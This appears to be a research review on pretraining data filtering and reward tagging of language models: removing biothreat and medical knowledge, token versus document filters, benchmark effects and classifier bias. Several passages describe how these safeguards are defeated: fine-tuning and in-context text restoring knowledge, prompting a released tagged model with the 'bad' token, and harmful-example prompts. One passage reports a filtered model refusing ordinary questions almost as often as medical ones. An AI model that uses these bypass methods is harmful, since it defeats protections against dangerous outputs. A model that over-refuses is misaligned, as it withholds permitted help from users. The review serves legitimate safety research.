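|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Keywords / keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Keywords / two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Two-stage / two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
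| Two-stage / keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 55.7% |

The filters removed most of the model's knowledge of the target subject. When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. General ability hardly changed. The average score on the four general tests fell by half a point with the crudest filter and rose with the other three filters.

The small differences are hard to interpret. MMLU scores are up to 1.8 points lower after filtering, and some of that loss is probably real because the test includes biology and medicine. But the unfiltered model scores 47.1% on LAMBADA in one of the paper's tables and 51.9% in another, so filtering's apparent gains on that test could be mostly noise. The results do rule out a large general loss from removing one document in twelve.

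The lower biology scores after filtering seem to reflect missing knowledge rather than trouble with the multiple-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 100,000 multiple-choice examples, from which they had removed the target subject. Both models gained about 2 points on the biothreat questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. If the filtered model had known the answers but struggled with the format, it should have caught up.

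The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge if someone supplied it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions based on biology abstracts, then tested their own models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, so filtering had removed facts without damaging the ability to read a technical text and reason about it. This is reassuring for developers who worry about filtering out too much, since a model with a search tool can make up for some of the loss.

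### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole text, even if only part of it is about the target subject. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which picked up basic French from documents that contained a French phrase or two, although its training data was meant to be in English. To keep the model from learning any French, a document filter would have to remove every English article with a French quotation, while a token filter would remove only the quotations.

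The experiments tested this on medicine. The goal was to train models that know as little medicine as possible but keep all other knowledge, especially of biology, which is closely related. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on FineWeb-Edu.

Finding medical tokens is harder than finding medical documents, because a word like "virus" can be medical in one article and about computer security in another. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of simpler features, and picked out 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on these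 labels and used it to score the whole corpus.

The researchers compared three treatments of medical text:

- **Document filtering** removes documents that a classifier judges to be medical.
- **Loss masking** leaves medical tokens in place but doesn't train the model to predict them.
- **Token removal** also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

One experiment compared filters of different strictness by training 521-million-parameter models on data with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. At any given loss on medical papers, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology papers than those trained with document filtering. Token filtering therefore did less damage to biology, the neighbouring subject, for the same effect on medicine, the target. Better labels can't explain this result, because the document classifier was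 more accurate at its own task, with an F1 score of 0.94 against 0.89 for the token classifier.

Documents mix subjects. An article about growing vegetables in water may mention salmonella in one sentence. If the filter keeps the article, the model learns a little medicine, but removing it also removes a page on farming. A stricter threshold reduces the first error and increases the second. Removing only the sentence about salmonella avoids most of both errors.

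The difference grew with scale. Rathi and Radford expressed the lost medical ability as wasted compute, by asking how little compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text:

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered at equal medical loss}}}$$

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. If data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 5.5 times smaller. By this estimate, the document-filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model did as well as one with about 21 million. The smallest model in the study was larger than that, so the 7,000-fold figure relies on extrapolation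 and is probably less reliable.

On multiple-choice tests, the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did as well as the unfiltered model in non-science subjects and in sciences other than biology and medicine, and token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. When asked open questions about health, they still used medical words, but seldom correctly, as in an answer that began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

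Loss masking keeps undesirable text in a model's context without training the model to predict it, so it shows how much a model learns from reading alone. After pretraining, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The token-removal model needed about 13 times as much text to catch up as a model whose knowledge had been erased after training by a standard method. The loss-masked model needed only about 3 times as much, and the document-filtered model 1.5 times. Since the loss-masked model caught up with less than a quarter of the text that the token-removal model needed, it had evidently learned something about medical words from having them in its context, even though it was never trained to predict them.

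Tagging trains a model to predict the flagged text, whereas loss masking only includes that text as context, so a tagged model should keep more of the content. The two studies of subject filtering are only indirect evidence about tagging, because neither trained a tagged model for comparison. It would be useful to train a version with a tag around each medical passage and test it on medical questions after a "good" token.

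### Fewer unique tokens

Filtering removes particular content and also leaves the developer with less text. If the training budget stays the same, the model has to train on some of the remaining text more than once, and it learns less from repeated text than from new text.

A third model would separate the two effects. It would train on a corpus from which the developer has removed the same amount of text at random, with the same amount of repetition. If $S$ is a benchmark score,

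$$S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{filtered}}=\underbrace{\big(S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{random}}\big)}_{\text{fewer unique tokens}}+\underbrace{\big(S_{\text{random}}-S_{\text{filtered}}\big)}_{\text{content}}$$

For example, suppose a model scores 60 when trained on the full corpus, 58 after random removal and 57 after filtering. Then two of the three lost points come from having less text and one from what the removed text contained. Tagging would avoid both losses, but the developer could also recover two of the points by finding additional acceptable text.

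The first term should be small when the filter removes little. O'Brien and colleagues repeated data so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. If the removed documents were of average length, a model trained without 8.4% of the documents would have reread only about 9% of the remaining text. The general scores barely moved, so neither term can have been large unless the two cancelled out.

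Quality filters differ from filters for harmful text because they often remove most of the corpus. They target text that is badly written or uninformative. In an appendix to *Introspective X Training*, Cui and colleagues compared filtering such text with tagging it. All the models trained with quality labels, including those that saw only the top tier, so the comparison tests which text to keep, not whether labels help. At high compute, the models trained on the top tier alone fell behind.

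Repetition probably explains at least part of this. Suppose the top tier makes up a fifth of a 100-billion-token corpus. A developer with a training budget of 20 billion tokens can use only the top tier without repeating any of it. With a budget of 100 billion tokens, the developer can train on the top tier five times or on the whole corpus once. At some point, a model learns more from a new but mediocre page than from another pass over an excellent one, even if the new page contains no special knowledge.

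When good text is scarce relative to compute, labels let the developer train on mediocre pages and still ask the model for text in the style of the best ones. This makes the case for tagging stronger, whatever the bad text contains. The case is weaker for toxicity, because a filter usually removes a small share of the corpus and more clean text is easy to find.

The toxic-text experiment has the reverse problem. In the main runs, Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models trained on more toxic text also trained on more text in total. They controlled for this on MMLU by comparing models at equal token counts, but their toxicity results come from the models with extra text.

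### When the knowledge is dangerous

Lost knowledge has been a drawback in the cases discussed so far, but it is the goal for instructions on making a pathogen more infectious. A method that preserves knowledge has the wrong effect for such text.

A tagged model learns dangerous text as fully as it learns any other text. The "good" token makes the model unlikely to reproduce it, but the knowledge stays in the parameters. If the developer releases those parameters, anyone can prompt the model with the "bad" token instead, which makes it more likely to produce the kind of text the developer wanted to avoid. Further training could also weaken the link between the tags and the model's behaviour.

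Filtering is much harder to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the target subject, over 10,000 steps, and the filtered ones were still resistant to relearning it. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid much of the circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' biothreat scores.

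But filtering doesn't protect against someone who supplies the information in the prompt. Circuit breaking did protect against this, and combining the two gave better protection against several attacks than either alone. No combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a relevant text in the prompt.

Filtering also seems to work much better for removing knowledge than for changing behavior. Maini and colleagues found that training only on the safest text made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues retested two of Maini's models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model had about the same general ability and resisted fine-tuning attacks only slightly better, but it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

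O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how much precise information the behaviour needs. A model must have read about a laboratory procedure to give its steps, but it can be rude without having read much abuse, because an insult needs only common words and an unpleasant tone. Removing toxic text therefore does little to stop a model from producing it, and may leave the model worse at recognizing it.

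Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model did worst, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the model with token removal only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease, presumably because both were unfamiliar. Unfamiliar words would not identify toxic language in the same way, since most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless text.

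Much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses, and a filter removes it for everyone, including vaccine researchers who need the same virology as a would-be attacker. For models that stay on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users access to a database of the sensitive material. A filtered model can read from it when needed, as the tests with abstracts showed, and the developer can refuse access to everyone else.

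## How tagged models do on tasks the tags never concerned

Most prompts have nothing to do with insults, phone numbers or Python style. If the developer puts "good" in front of such a prompt anyway, the tag might change the answer. Without a tag, the prompt is a kind of text the model rarely saw in training. These problems have different causes, and a model can have either one without the other.

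### How a tag can change an unrelated answer

The "good" token shifts the odds between two answers only if the scorer flags one more often than the other, which can happen even when the task and the preference seem unrelated.

Suppose somebody asks a model about a sexually transmitted infection, and the tags come from a toxicity classifier. The model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and a vague, wrong one 40% of the time. The correct answer uses anatomical words, so the classifier flags 40% of its phrasings, compared with 5% for the wrong answer. (All these numbers are invented.)

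| | All phrasings | Unflagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

An ideal tagged model gives the correct answer with probability 0.36/0.74, or about 49%, after a "good" token and 0.24/0.26, or about 92%, after a "bad" token. The model still has the knowledge, but the "good" tag makes it less likely to give the correct answer.

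The tag multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. This puts the wrong answer slightly ahead, so a test that takes the most probable answer would mark the question as failed. If the model had started at 90%, it would have ended at 85% and passed. In this example, a correct answer stays ahead if it starts above about 61%, so only questions the model was unsure about are at risk. A stronger model should therefore lose less from the same tag.

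Test format also affects the results. Many multiple-choice tests require only a letter, and a toxicity classifier would give B and C similar scores. A model could score normally on such a test and still give worse answers in full sentences.

### What the benchmarks can detect

Tagged models roughly matched standard ones on GLUE and LAMBADA, but these benchmarks have little to do with toxicity. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned their models to classify text for GLUE, so the models wrote no answers that the "good" tag could distort. LAMBADA has models predict the last word of a passage, which is seldom an insult. The scores are good evidence that tags don't affect unrelated skills, but they can't show what happens when the tag and the answer are correlated.

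The privacy tags do partly concern LAMBADA, because the missing word in a passage is often a character's name and the privacy detector flags names. The tagged model did slightly better than the standard one, although the "good" tag could have lowered its score by steering it away from names. A tag covers only one sentence, however, so a single tag at the start of the passage would have had little influence on the last word.

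The tagged models fell behind on HumanEval, which tests coding, and the Python style tags do concern code. The models also had to write nearly all of each function without tags, so their lower scores mix the effect of training on style tags with the effect of writing without them.

Cui and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they ran the same 7.5-billion-parameter model with each of their quality labels in turn. In this training run, only some of the maths and code documents had labels.

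| Label before the question | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU | RACE | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 46.8 |
| Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 48.7 | 75.1 | 46.6 |
| Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 50.7 | 75.3 | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 50.8 | 75.1 | 53.1 |
| High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.0 | 75.2 | 51.7 |

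Scores on RACE, a reading comprehension test, barely change with the label. On GSM8K, the model solves twice as many math problems after "high" as after "low". Both results fit the prediction that a label matters where it is correlated with the right answer and has almost no effect elsewhere.

The average for "low" is only 0.2 points below the score with no label, but it includes a loss of 9.7 points on GSM8K and a gain of 9.4 on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

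Every label, even the one for bad text, raised the MBPP score by 7 to 9 points, so quality can't be the main reason for the gain. Only some maths and code documents had labels, so any label also marked a text as belonging to that subset. The model probably learned this association, and the label then steered it towards the kind of code found there.

### The wrong function name

Cui and colleagues had to change the MBPP test, and the scores in the table come from the changed version. On the original version, adding a label lowered the model's pass rate from 49.6% to 21.8% with "high" and to 12.5% with "medium-high".

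MBPP tests a solution by calling a function by a specific name, which is given in the prompt. When the expected name was `find_Volume`, the model with the "high" label wrote a function called `calculate_triangular_prism_volume`. It used a wrong name in 58% of its attempts, compared with 4% without a label. Nearly all attempts with a wrong name failed, regardless of the quality of the code. Among attempts with the right name, 53.9% passed with the "high" label and 50.3% passed without a label.

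So Cui and colleagues put the function's first line, including its name, into the prompt. The score with "high" rose to 59.4, well above the 52.1 without a label. They call the original failure an evaluation artifact, and it is indeed weak evidence about whether the model can program. It would still be a nuisance in practice, because a programmer whose other files call `find_Volume` would get the same error as the test.

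In a second example, Cui and colleagues trained the model further on a code corpus with labels throughout. The model scored lower with the "high" label than with "medium-low", at 36.0 versus 44.8 on HumanEval and 50.3 versus 60.6 on MBPP. With "high", its code was longer, and 11.7% of MBPP attempts failed because they imported a library that the test environment lacked, compared with 4.1% for "medium-low". Only about 3.5% of the corpus had the top grade, and Cui and colleagues think this text was stylistically narrow. The "high" label apparently led the model to reproduce the style of this text as well as its quality.

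A developer who tags only part of a corpus can avoid some of this by choosing the tagged documents at random, so that whether a document is tagged doesn't depend on its source. But randomizing doesn't help if the scorer gives higher scores to long functions or to code that uses certain libraries.

### Classifiers that flag dialects and identities

Toxicity classifiers do flag harmless text because of its vocabulary, as the example about infections assumed, and much of the evidence concerns dialect. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that toxicity datasets often associate the toxic label with African-American English and with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Methods that rely on these datasets also steer a model away from harmless text.

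In one study, detoxification disproportionately worsened models' predictions of African-American English and of text that mentions minorities. The detoxified models also wrote worse continuations when the prompt was in African-American English.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports the same imbalance between dialects. A classifier scored the output of a model trained on filtered text as considerably more toxic after prompts in African-American English than after prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both, so much of the gap probably came from the classifier.

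These results come from other detoxification methods and can't be converted into a loss for tagged models. Tagging should do less harm in one respect, since the model still trains on the flagged dialect at full weight. But if 6% of sentences in standard English and only 2% of those in African-American English pass the threshold for "good" text, asking for "good" text cuts an ideal tagged model's odds of writing the dialect to a third. The model may still correctly answer a question asked in that dialect, but it is more likely to reply in standard English and may predict the user's own words less well. GLUE and LAMBADA weren't designed to measure either effect.

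Small biases in the classifier matter more when the threshold is strict. In the 2023 toxicity experiment, the cut-off was 0.00056, and only about 5% of sentences scored low enough to be tagged "good". If the word "Muslim" raises a sentence's score from 0.0004 to 0.0008, the sentence is tagged "bad", even though the classifier hasn't mistaken it for abuse. Detoxify, the classifier in that experiment, was trained on a dataset designed for evaluating unintended bias, which may have reduced the problem, but even a slight remaining bias could matter.

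More recent work suggests that the choice of scorer makes a large difference. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages from August 2024 and counted the sentences about named people that each removed. One toxicity classifier removed 0.9% of the sentences naming Western women and 0.3% of those naming Western men. A list of banned words removed 4.2% and 2.3%. But Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier, removed nearly equal shares, 0.13% and 0.11%.

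Two filters for text quality had the opposite bias. The stricter one removed about 45% of the sentences naming Western men and 33% of those naming Western women, so a quality tag can be as biased as a toxicity tag. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted removed sentences without checking whether each was harmful, so some of the gap in the toxicity filters may reflect real abuse of women online. Still, a developer would want to run a similar count on a scorer before using it to tag a whole corpus.

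### Why untagged text is unfamiliar

Korbak and colleagues put one of two tags in front of every training sentence except a randomly chosen 1%. At the start of a new sentence, a well-trained model should therefore give the two tags a combined probability of about 99%, leaving about 1% for all ordinary words.

If the text continues without a tag, the first word has about a hundredth of the probability it would have in a standard model, which adds $\log 100$, or about 4.6, to the loss. Averaged over a sentence of 20 tokens, this is 0.23 per token, or a 26% rise in perplexity. If every sentence in training had a tag, the probability of an ordinary word in that position could fall close to zero, and the penalty would be much larger.

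This helps explain why leaving some sentences untagged was useful. It brought the models slightly closer to GPT-3 and hardly affected alignment. Korbak and colleagues suspect the models moved closer because GPT-3's writing contains no tags. To measure the KL divergence for prose, they put "good" in front of each GPT-3 sample but don't mention adding tags between its sentences, though they did add them between lines of code. The measure may therefore have penalized the tagged models for expecting tags that the samples lacked. If so, their good results on it are somewhat more impressive.

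Blocking the tags when the model writes removes this penalty, because the 99% probability it gave to tags goes back to ordinary words. But a document without tags is still unfamiliar to the model. With 1% of sentences untagged at random, a 20-sentence document would have no tags about once in $10^{40}$ documents, so training prepared the model for an occasional missing tag but not for a whole page of plain text.

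In theory, a model with no tag should average its two modes:

$$p(x)=p(\text{good})\,p(x\mid\text{good})+p(\text{bad})\,p(x\mid\text{bad})$$

In the example about infections, this gives $0.74\times0.49+0.26\times0.92$, or about 0.60, so the correct answer returns to its old probability. The model's toxicity would also return to normal. But a network has to learn this average from untagged text, and it may get it wrong if it trained on very little.

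### Ending the training without tags

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* measures how much ability a model can lose. Its 1.6-billion-parameter models trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. For some of the models, each training document began with the address of its source website. The tests below used no addresses.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA | Average of ten tests |
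|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addresses | 75.1 | 42.7 | 66.7 | 46.0 | 55.7 |
| Addresses throughout | 72.4 | 28.8 | 61.5 | 42.6 | 50.3 |
| Addresses on 90% of text, mixed | 72.5 | 43.1 | 66.9 | 50.0 | 56.4 |
| Addresses first, last 10% plain | 75.7 | 44.1 | 67.3 | 51.2 | 56.7 |

The model with addresses throughout lost 5.4 points on average. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Using plain text for the last tenth of training, about 16 billion tokens, put the model slightly ahead of the standard one. The model with addresses throughout probably had the knowledge but couldn't use it properly without an address, since 16 billion tokens are unlikely to have taught all the science it seemed to lack.

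The method in the last row is MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown). The model trains with addresses for the first 90% of the run and on plain text for the rest, without restarting the learning rate schedule. A plain-text phase of 10–20% of the run worked best. MeCo matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens while using a third less data. Each result comes from a single run, although the paper argues that chance variation should be small.

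MeCo differs from reward-tagged pretraining in two ways that affect how well its result applies. It doesn't train the model to predict the addresses, because doing so slightly lowered scores in early experiments. An address also carries much more information than "good" or "bad". Replacing every address with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents by source. Keeping only the ending, such as "org", reduced the average to 56.2. Two toxicity tags carry even less information about a text's source, so they probably wouldn't speed up training much. The plain phase should still be useful with them, because it addresses a problem that any tag can cause.

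A plain phase might also weaken the tags. It didn't remove their effect in MeCo, where adding a suitable invented address to each test raised the average from 56.7 to 57.2, while the same addresses did almost nothing for the standard model. Toxicity tags carry a further risk, because the last part of training would include untagged toxic text. The "good" token might still work, but without it the model would behave more like an ordinary, unaligned one.

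Other results suggest that plain text can come earlier. Cui and colleagues started some of their experiments from a model that had already seen 95 billion tokens of plain text, then trained it further on maths or code with a label on every document. Without a label at test time, it scored higher on GSM8K (48.2 against 43.9) and HumanEval (37.5 against 35.6) than a model given standard training, but lower on MATH (35.2 against 38.9). The paper's tables give different scores for it on MBPP, 40.1 and 47.8, both below the standard model's 49.6. The results are mixed, but they show no general collapse like the one in the model trained with addresses throughout.

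An untagged question is no problem for the model that Maini and colleagues trained, since their harm tag never appears in safe text.

### What happens under the "bad" tag

Korbak and colleagues report no benchmark scores for models prompted with the "bad" token. The toxicity model tends to write toxic text after that token, but it doesn't necessarily lack knowledge, since about 95% of the sentences in its training data had the "bad" tag and most of them were presumably ordinary prose.

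Much of what the tagged models learned from "bad" sentences must have been available after "good", which is reassuring, at least for common knowledge. Without this carryover, a model started with "good" would have had only about 5% of the corpus to draw on, or roughly 166 million tokens, and would probably have ended up much further from GPT-3 than the standard model did. Instead, the tagged models had the best balance of alignment and closeness to GPT-3.

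There are direct measurements for other kinds of tags. The MeCo model's scores on four question-answering tests fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points when the prompt began with the address of 4chan. The address of a trivia site raised them by 1.1 to 6.2 points, though neither address gives away any answers. A source with a bad reputation seems to make the model slightly worse at school science, but some of this small effect could be noise, since each test used 1,000 questions.

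A low-quality label can hurt performance more. When Cui and colleagues trained a model only on labelled maths, it scored 28.7 on GSM8K when prompted with the label "low", 48.2 with no label and 52.1 with "medium". In the corresponding code experiment, "low" didn't hurt performance, and the model scored 58.5 on MBPP, compared with 49.6 from standard training. Their grading criteria were written for general text, and they acknowledge that these may not capture code quality. On most tasks, a toxicity tag should affect performance more like "low" did in the code experiment than in the maths one, because rudeness and correctness are only loosely related.

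### Reasoning, other languages and long tasks

Fine-tuning with quality labels had mixed effects on difficult reasoning. On one dataset of long solutions, labels raised the score on AMC, a maths competition, from 61.5 to 69.8, but lowered it on the harder AIME 2025 from 27.1 to 25.3. On another dataset, AIME 2024 rose from 29.3 to 33.6 and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 17.9 to 17.2. So labels don't prevent a model from following a long argument. These results are weaker evidence about toxicity or privacy tags, which don't favour correct answers.

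Languages other than English could be a weak point. The MeCo experiments used only English text, and an English toxicity classifier may give almost arbitrary scores to Swahili. If it misses all the insults, it might tag nearly everything "good", and the tags would do little for safety in Swahili. If unfamiliar words raise its scores, it would tag nearly everything "bad", and a Swahili prompt after a "good" token would be a combination that was rare in the training data. The model's loss of ability in Swahili could then be large even if its English benchmark results looked fine.

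Agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, would expose both kinds of problem. Web pages, error messages and files reach the model without tags, so most of its context may be plain text even if the developer puts a "good" tag at the start. Small effects can also compound over many steps. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of such tasks. If a tag lowers the rate per step to 97%, the model finishes only 22%, whereas its score on a benchmark with one short answer per question would drop by one point.

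Tools also have fixed names, and the renamed MBPP functions show how a tag can make a model get a name wrong even when its code is otherwise sound. A developer with a tagged model could test for this without another pretraining run by giving it the same long tasks with "good", with "bad" and with no tag, and checking which steps fail.
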